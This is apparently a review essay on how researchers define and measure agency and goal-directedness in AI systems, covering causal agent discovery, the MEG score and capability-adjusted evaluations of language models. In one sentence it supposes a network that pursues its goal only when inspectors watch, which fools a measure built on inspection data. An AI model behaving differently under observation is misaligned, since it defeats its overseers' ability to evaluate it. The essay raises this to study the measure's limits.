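*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it perfectly, but nobody would say the rock is trying to keep the water in, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this rock to criticise definitions that consider only what a system actually does, such as the one in *Agents and Devices*.

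This definition is still behavioural, but a log of past behaviour is no longer enough to apply it, because someone has to change the world and see how the system responds. It also works better for very simple systems. When a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, every policy is too short for a goal to describe it more briefly, but the policy can still change when its consequences do.

### A mouse on ice

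In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left.

A causal model of this has three variables: the choice $D$, the new position $X$, and $U$, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Arrows run $D \to X \to U$, because the choice affects the position and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, which says how its value depends on the variables with arrows into it. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

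$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70,$$

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

An experimenter can intervene on this system in two ways. She can pick the mouse up in a single round, after it has chosen, and put it down on the left. This sets $X$ but gives the mouse no reason to choose differently next time. Or she can change the floor permanently, so that $p$ falls to 0.25, and let the mouse learn this over many rounds. After this change, choosing right gets the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

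To represent lasting changes like this, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a mechanism variable. Here $\tilde X$ stands for the iciness of the floor, $\tilde U$ for where the cheese tends to be, and $\tilde D$ for the mouse's decision rule, the part of its policy that it follows within a round. Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. Much work on causality assumes that they don't, which is reasonable for physical laws. The law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, stays the same when someone builds a town on a mountain. An agent's decision rule breaks this assumption because it depends on other mechanisms, and the definition uses that dependence to identify agents.

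The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so there are arrows from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ and from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Further interventions show which of the two the mouse cares about for its own sake.

| Chance of landing where it chose, $p$ | Chance that the cheese is on the right, $q$ | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
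|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

In the fourth row, a fair coin decides where the cheese goes, so the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting it. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which mattered only because it affected that chance. In the last row, the floor is so slippery that the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it lands, so it has no reason to respond to changes in the cheese either. This confirms that the mouse was responding because of what its choice could achieve.

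Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ terminal if it passes two tests. The rule $\tilde V$ must still respond to $\tilde W$ when the experimenter stops $W$ from affecting anything, and it must no longer respond when the experimenter stops $V$ from affecting anything. The cheese arrow passes, since $U$ has no effects to stop. The ice arrow fails the first test.

### From experiments to a labelled graph

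The full procedure takes experimental results as its input and does not need to know in advance which variable is the decision.

1. For every ordered pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the others, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanism variables, and therefore 30 pairs.
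2. For every arrow between two mechanism variables, the experimenter carries out the two tests above and marks the arrow as terminal if it passes.
3. A terminal arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ makes $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Any variable without such an arrow, in or out, is just part of the environment. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the only terminal arrow runs from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. The procedure therefore labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as its utility and the position as part of the environment.

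Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure is correct under five assumptions. Suppose that a system really does consist of agents and their environment, and that $\mathcal G_{\text{real}}$ is the graph with the true labels. If $\mathcal G_{\text{model}}$ is the graph that the procedure produces, then $\mathcal G_{\text{model}}=\mathcal G_{\text{real}}$. The assumptions are as follows:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. This rules out a robot and a human who share a utility, whom the procedure would count as a single agent.
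- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation and under every change of mechanism, so they must know about each change and respond to it perfectly.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise the mouse might switch sides for no reason in the last two rows of the table, and the experimenter would mistake this for a response.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

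Much of the proof depends on the last assumption. The experimenter can arrange the mechanisms between a decision and its utility so that the utility copies the decision, and the agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the final link, the agent chooses 0, and if the experimenter disconnects the decision from its effects, the agent stops responding. A terminal arrow must therefore appear. Conversely, a variable that is not a utility can affect an agent's expected utility only through its further effects, so once the experimenter has blocked these, no agent has a reason to respond to it.

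The theorem is narrower than the phrase "discovering agents" suggests. It starts from a system of ideal players and shows that the experiments will find them. It does not prove that anything the experiments identify in a real system is an agent, because the fourth assumption is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. Kenton and colleagues note that under weaker conditions the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* by Kenton et al., the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

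### The rewired thermostat

The thermostat can be modeled with three variables: the switch, the room's temperature and the occupants' comfort. Replacing the heater with an air conditioner is an intervention on the temperature's mechanism. The metal strip still closes the switch whenever the room is cold, and as Levine notes, each drop in temperature then causes more cooling. The strip's rule does not change in response to the intervention, so there is no arrow into the switch's mechanism and the thermostat is not an agent.

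Kenton and colleagues point out that the result changes if the experimenter intervenes earlier. If the designers had known that the switch would run a cooler, they would have built a thermostat that closes the switch when the room is warm. If the occupants had preferred 18 degrees, they would have set the thermostat to 18. These responses are terminal, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent whose utility is comfort.

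A neural network trained to behave like the thermostat gives the same two results. If its weights are frozen and the switch is then connected to a cooler, the network will chill the room, just as the metal strip does. If the engineers retrain it with the cooler connected, it will learn to use the switch the other way round.

The process of creation is worth including because it can contain the reason for a system's behaviour. The thermostat closes its switch in the cold because its designers expected this to warm the room, and it only carries out their decision. The rock has no such history, unless a plumber chose it because it fitted. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. In the comments on *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), a forum summary of the paper, co-author Tom Everitt applies the same idea to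 a spinal reflex. He treats the reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

In a comment about *Discovering Agents* on the LessWrong forum, Roman Leventov replies that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find "a system with its creation process" highly counterintuitive. His complaint is fair, and the choice of what to include matters in practice. Someone explaining why a thermostat has its rule should include the designers, but someone predicting what it will do after tomorrow's rewiring should leave them out, because they won't be there to help. Everitt hopes to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves without needing to evolve or train again, but calls his thoughts on this half-developed.

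In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest considering how fast a system adapts. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Intervening over different periods would reveal this speed, which is more informative than a single yes-or-no answer.

### An actor and its critic

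Many reinforcement learning systems train both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the actor's action $A$ changes the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic supplies $Q$, a list of predicted rewards. The actor's utility is $Y=Q(A)$, the prediction for the action it took. The critic's utility is $W=-(R-Y)^2$, which is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward.

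Suppose pressing a red button brings a reward of 1 and pressing a blue one brings nothing, and the experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the experimenter also keeps the critic's list unchanged, the actor goes on pressing red, because it only follows the list. There is therefore no arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's. The critic does respond to the swap when it is free to learn. The procedure finds two agents, an actor whose objective is a high prediction and a critic whose objective is an accurate one.

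Neither the actor nor the critic pursues the reward itself, although the system as a whole plainly does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already raised a related puzzle in 2019. If the critic is modelled as the only agent, which seems reasonable, the standard analysis of incentives concludes that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. The procedure rules out this model because the actor's mechanism also has a terminal arrow into it.

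Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser model whose only variables are the action, the state and the reward. The critic is no longer a variable, so the experimenter does not hold it fixed. When the buttons swap, the critic learns the new rewards and the actor starts pressing blue. This model has one agent, whose utility is the reward. The earlier paper did not argue that the coarser model is legitimate, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies a proof. It shows that for every change to a mechanism in the coarse model, there is a corresponding change in the detailed one such that both models predict the same distribution for the action, the state and the reward.

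### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

The same machine thus contains two agents or one, depending on which variables the modeller includes. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on such choices. They build on a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that each condition involves an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

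Quantities such as the best available policy can change depending on where one draws the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, for a neural network that learns from its observations, one could draw the boundary around all its layers and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers.

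A bird is the source of its action when it flaps its wings, but a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Abel and colleagues cite *Discovering Agents* as a recent causal account of roughly this distinction, and quote its statement that the result depends on the choice of variables.

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so even a rock can be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Picking out the meaningful goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of whether the description is useful, and different principles give different answers.

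Whether a policy adapts depends on which changes one looks for. A policy that heats when cold and stops when warm adapts if one looks for changes in output when the input changes, but not if one looks for changes in output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They make a strong case that some choice of frame is unavoidable. But calling that choice arbitrary goes further, and fixing the choice of variables answers more of the objection than they acknowledge.

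Two observers who agree on the variables and on how to change each one will draw the same arrows, so they can't choose where to locate the source of action. This approach also removes most of the empty goals. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that any variable counts as an agent if it is given a constant utility function, the same problem that made the simplest definition of agency trivial. They therefore require a "non-trivial" agent to change its behaviour under at least one change to the other mechanisms. This rules out the rock and a broken thermostat whose output never varies.

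The fixed variables do not guarantee that the procedure identifies the right goal. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the mouse still responds to the ice, but its position is now the last variable in the chain. The procedure will then label position as the utility, as if the mouse simply liked being on the right. Even with the right variable, the arrows do not show whether the agent wants more or less of it. Jørgensen and colleagues mention two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. Both respond to changes in what affects that number, and only their actual choices show the difference.

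The choice of variables can change which one is identified as the decision and which as the utility. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Without correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. All three models contain an agent, and zac_kenton wrote in the forum comments that he expected merging variables to generally preserve whether there is an agent, though not how many. He had no results to support this. Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved part of it. If none of the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse variable respond to anything, the coarse variable cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided the coarse model keeps different values of that variable's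 direct causes distinct.

This does not help with the thermostat, where the variables stay the same and the answer depends on whether the experimenter swaps the heater before or after the thermostat is designed. A frame therefore has to specify both the variables and when the interventions happen.

### Testing a trained network

Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, raised a related difficulty in the forum discussion. The definition works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come with this division. Everitt agreed, and replied that repetition provides a way to make it. If a system plays the same game many times, its decision rule is the behavior it settles into, and a change to a mechanism is one that applies in every round.

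That works for a network still in training. The engineers change how its actions affect the world, train it until its behaviour settles, and compare the result with the original. They would have to do this at least twice for every mechanism they want to test, and again with the relevant effects disconnected. zac_kenton estimates that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of variables, which is feasible for a small network in a simulated room but not for a large language model. This doesn't worry Everitt, who values the experiment because being able to run it in principle makes an argument about agency precise, even if nobody runs it.

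Retraining also produces a different network. Suppose the temperature network was rewarded for holding 20 degrees but learned to pursue something else that happened to coincide with 20 degrees during training. If the engineers connect a cooler and train again, the new network will learn to hold 20 degrees with the cooler. The test then shows that the training process adapts to obtain reward, which the engineers already knew because they wrote the reward, but it doesn't show what the original network was pursuing.

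The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and change the environment after training. Kenton and colleagues expect that a frozen policy will in general not be an agent. This is clearly right for a network that receives only the latest temperature, but a network with memory could detect that the room cools whenever the switch is on and reverse its use of the switch within an hour. Neither its weights nor its policy would have changed, because the policy is a rule from complete histories to actions and always included what to do if the switch turned out to run a cooler. Similarly, the ideal agent that uses Bayes's rule learns from everything it observes while following a single policy throughout.

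Such a network can pass or fail depending on what the experimenter counts as a round. If each day is a round, the network follows a different rule on Tuesday than it did on Monday, so it has adapted. If the whole month is one round, it has followed one rule throughout. Leventov makes a similar point about people, who can change how they make a certain kind of decision after a single event. Short rounds seem better for predicting what a network will do next, because they count the adaptation that can happen without an engineer.

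Language models are well suited to short rounds because people can teach them some things in the prompt, as MacDermott and colleagues observe. An experimenter could tell a frozen model that a tool now does the opposite of what it used to do, and see whether the model uses it differently. This test is easy to run, but the result is hard to interpret if the model's behavior doesn't change. The model may have no goal that the tool serves, or it may have one but not believe the prompt.

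## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Testing whether a system adapts gives a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't distinguish systems that adapt well from those that adapt badly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues treat goal pursuit as a matter of degree. They suppose that a system has a certain goal, work out how an imperfect pursuer of that goal would behave, and measure how much better this predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

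### One choice between two options

Their main example is another mouse, which can tell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right. The two positions are equally likely. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

A perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way, so if we only considered perfect ones, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of success. For each expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, where entropy measures randomness. This policy gets the cheese as often as required and otherwise assumes nothing about the mouse. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of all these model policies for a utility function $U$, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

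$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \hat\pi(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. For each one, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is the information the system has when it decides, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the model policy $\hat\pi$ predicted the choice, and the second measures how well a uniform guess would have done. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the situations and choices that the real policy produces. Taking the maximum selects the level of success that fits best. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

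With a single decision, every model policy has the form

$$\hat\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where $s$ is what the mouse observes and $\beta$ is a "rationality parameter". At $\beta=0$ the model tosses a coin. As $\beta$ grows it chooses the better option more and more reliably, and when $\beta$ is negative it prefers the worse one. The model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta=\ln 2$. Its average log probability is then $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$. A coin toss would give $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. The same calculation gives the scores of other mice:

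| What the mouse does | Score for cheese, in nats |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 |
| Always goes right, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Goes towards it 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never goes towards it | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but a desire for cheese doesn't help to predict it.

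One can read the score as evidence. Each decision by the perfect mouse doubles the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis over chance, so 20 decisions raise them from even to about a million to one. Twenty typical decisions by the 80% mouse raise the odds to only about 47 to 1.

Chance is a weak baseline, though. The thermostat only tied in *Agents and Devices*, but here it scores the full 0.69 for comfort if it gets cold and warm readings equally often and always switches correctly, and a learned thermostat that behaves the same way gets the same score.

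MEG improves on how Orseau and colleagues handled mistakes. They treated all wrong actions as equally likely, but in MEG a serious mistake is much less likely than a minor one, which seems truer of most things that pursue goals.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the score. It is never negative, and it cannot exceed the sum of $\ln|D|$ over all decisions, which is about 6.9 for ten two-way choices. Raw scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not comparable. If the system's decisions have no effect on the utility, the score is zero. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant does not change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. This last property corrects a fault in a standard formula from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, which in effect fixes $\beta$ at 1. For the mouse that always gets the cheese,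 that formula gives an average log probability of −0.13 with payoffs of 1 and −1 but −0.018 with payoffs of 2 and −2, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer specify a class of utility functions. The score is then the highest that any function in the class achieves.

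The observer can also just name some target variables, and the class then contains every utility function of those variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers missing it, or doesn't care.

They also prove a theorem about means and ends. Suppose the decisions $D$ affect a later variable $T$ only through an earlier one, $S$, so that $D$ and $T$ are independent once we know $S$. Then

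$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

This is because any utility function $U_T$ on $T$ can be converted into one on $S$ by giving each value $s$ the average utility that follows from it, $U_S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)$. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so every model policy for $T$ is also a model policy for $S$. A system directed at next week's temperature is therefore at least as directed at tomorrow's state of the building, provided the description of that state includes everything through which the system affects next week's temperature.

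This helps an observer detect a long-term goal early, but it also means the observer cannot tell from the score whether the system pursues tomorrow's state for its own sake. The test for terminal arrows in *Discovering Agents* could show this.

### Computing the score

The algorithms apply to Markov decision processes, which are problems that unfold in steps, with each new state depending only on the last state and action. For a given $\beta$, the computer works backwards from the final step to find a value for each action $a$ in each state $s$:

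$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(s',a')}\right].$$

Here $U_t$ is the utility at step $t$ and $s'$ is the next state. The logarithm of the sum is a softened version of the value of the best next action, and it accounts for later mistakes. Under the model policy, each action has probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t(s,a)}$.

The remaining task is to find the best $\beta$. The slope of the average log probability with respect to $\beta$ is the real policy's average utility minus the model's. For the 80% mouse, the search might start at $\beta=0$, where the model earns 0 on average and the mouse earns 0.6. The search then raises $\beta$ until the model also earns 0.6, which happens at $\ln 2$. The average log probability has only one peak, so the search cannot stop at the wrong one. For a perfect mouse, $\beta$ rises forever, but the score still converges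 to 0.69.

When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the computer adjusts the network's weights along with $\beta$. This search can miss the best values, so it gives only a lower bound on the measure. Both versions also require running other policies in the same environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff that runs between them. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of blowing it one square closer to the edge. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 at every other square. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and, for each size, scored an optimal policy.

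| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it, though the small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this pattern. The last column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. In the first row, the search found a worse explanation than the true reward, so it can matter in practice that the search gives only a lower bound.

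In the other experiment, the policy chose at random some of the time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.95 with 30% and 0.20 with 50%. The best utility functions found scored 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9 at the same three levels. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large, probably because the model of mistakes makes stepping off a cliff very improbable, whereas these policies are as likely to step off it as to make any other error.

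### Accidents, variables and avoidance

A rock that happens to fit a pipe gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping the water in. Suppose that rocks come in eight sizes, only one of which stops the water, and treat the rock's size as a decision. This rock has the one optimal size, so it scores $\ln 8$, or about 2.08 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues name this kind of problem as the main drawback of their score compared with *Discovering Agents*. MEG describes behaviour in the situations that actually arise, and a goal that predicts behaviour there may not predict it elsewhere. They suggest also calculating the score under interventions. This works for the rock. If an experimenter tries it in pipes of eight different widths, it fits only one, no better than a randomly chosen size would do, and its score falls to zero. But they leave this extension to future work, and someone would still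 have to decide which interventions to try on a trained network. Without interventions, a network that holds 20 degrees only in front of inspectors will get the maximum score for the goal of holding 20 degrees if all the data come from inspections.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, by the same construction that made every policy a maximiser of some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out of the target variables, and accept that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. Leaving the actions out does not help if another target variable, such as a log file, records them. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's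 goal depends on. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the score measures how much evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a lack of evidence does not show that there is no goal. This is fair, but it means that a low score cannot show that a system is harmless.

As the last two rows of the mouse table show, a mouse that never goes near the cheese gets the same score for goal-directedness towards it as one that always gets it. This is because consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently getting it, and requires the same knowledge of where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative whenever a policy does worse than chance, but say they left this out for simplicity. The unsigned score is suitable for detecting that a system is pursuing something, but anyone who reports it should also give the sign of $\beta$.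 Otherwise, a medical system that reliably harmed patients would get the same score for their health as one that reliably healed them.

### Networks and language models

Researchers can't feasibly apply the test in *Agents and Devices* or the CliffWorld calculation to a language model, so they have tried less direct methods.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which trained classifiers to tell sparse training signals from dense ones in LLaMA-2-7B, is now mainly of historical interest. It reports an accuracy of over 70% for densely trained copies of the model. But in ten-state decision problems, a much simpler setting, its classifiers were not good enough to separate policies optimal for sparse reward functions from those optimal for dense ones, even though the researchers knew exactly which were which. The paper also found that the method depends on the structure of the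 environment. In problems with random transitions, the best policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over all policies, and the most common one appeared at most three times. In these problems, being optimal for a random reward function hardly distinguishes a policy from one chosen at random.

A model can also fail at a task because it is not capable enough, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do given its capabilities:

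$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

$R_\pi$ is the total reward that the model earns, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c$ ranges over policies with the model's level of capability. Suppose random towers of two blocks average 15 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm but would average 17 cm if it fully used its abilities. The score is then $1.5/2=0.75$. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it uses those measurements as well as possible.

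The tasks take place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 16 readings of each, this falls to about 4%. Other tasks ask the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while random actions and passages from Wikipedia interfere, or to do all of this without knowing the heights.

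Everitt and colleagues find out what a model is capable of by testing it on each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. A simulation then applies errors of this size to every block, picks the two that seem tallest and calculates the tower's true height. They repeat this 10,000 times to estimate how well the model could do.

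Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all available in spring 2025, and ran every task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. When they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell well short of its estimated ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

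The length of the text does not fully explain the drop, although language models often do worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task.

*GDM paper*, a forum post about the Google DeepMind (GDM) study, objects that the test is mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scoring above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. The tasks therefore leave little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. The post also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts, so that one can calculate the overall result from the results of the parts.

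The method also assumes that a model uses more of its ability on the small tests than on the large task. If it uses equally little in both, the simulation underestimates its ability and the score comes out near 1. The score concerns only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. A model could therefore score low because it is pursuing another goal well.

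### Comparing actions with beliefs

Even a capable system will act wrongly if it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's actions with its apparent beliefs. In the experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through square mazes 7 to 15 cells wide and received the whole maze as text at every step.

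The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the maze had a door that needed a key, the model reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

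They then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each maze cell from the model's internal activations just before it began to reason. The best probes were correct about 70 to 75% of the time. They tended to place the model and the goal in patches of cells around their correct positions, and often missed walls.

These decoded maps make it possible to compare the model's moves with its beliefs about the maze. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

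This may well be true, but the figures support it only weakly. Averaged over the maze sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze, so the real maze explains the model's behaviour better than its supposed beliefs do. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess, and find that the fit improves when they allow several possible positions for the model and the goal. The fit would improve somewhat anyway, because more positions give each move more ways to count as correct. A move that is wrong in the real maze can also be right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open mazes, where two of the four directions are often equally good. In the densest mazes, where chance helps less, the map explained only 37.4% of wrong moves.

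There is also some evidence of planning. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. For the next five moves together, the best figure was 7.3%, from before the reasoning. This is low, but guessing would succeed only 0.1% of the time. However, the results don't show that the model uses the information the probes find. When the researchers altered the activations to move the goal or the model, the model's choices changed only if all layers were altered at once. Altering a single layer at the positions the probes read had no effect.

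### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the observer's chosen model and does not reveal a property of the system itself.

Some of their counterexamples are not problems for MEG. In one, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is as good as any other. They suggest that the result depends on how one formalises the case. But if both directions have the same expected utility, every model policy chooses between them with equal probability, so the score is zero.

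Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want cheese now or merely at some point. They see no general way to choose between these descriptions. The same problem appears in MEG's own CliffWorld experiment. The researchers built a policy for a goal of four squares, but that goal scored 18.9 and a narrower one scored 35.4, so choosing the goal with the highest score would have identified the wrong one.

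However, one can answer many of these questions by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, feeding the mouse beforehand, or blocking the nearest goal squares to see whether the agent heads for the others. Only differences that no experiment could reveal are left for the observer to decide.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can watch each other. One mouse moves away from the cheese, and the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which is a serious obstacle to using the measures on systems that deal with people. But a quantity can be objective even if finding it takes too much computation to be practical, like the value of the opening position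 in chess.

They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while representing only something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than they claim, because a network computes the same function when its hidden units are reordered, which makes goals hard to detect from raw weights even when they clearly differ. Probes of activations, like those in the maze study, avoid some of this difficulty.

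Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score such as "75% goal-directed" means very little until we know the goal, the variables and the situations. But observers who agree on these will get the same result, as with the arrows in *Discovering Agents*. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

They would rather watch AI systems in realistic simulations and look for persistence or sensitivity to norms, without attributing goals. They admit that the ways people use these systems will change, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic. An observer would still have to decide what to simulate and which behaviour counts as persistence.

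## What competent behaviour proves about a network's internal structure

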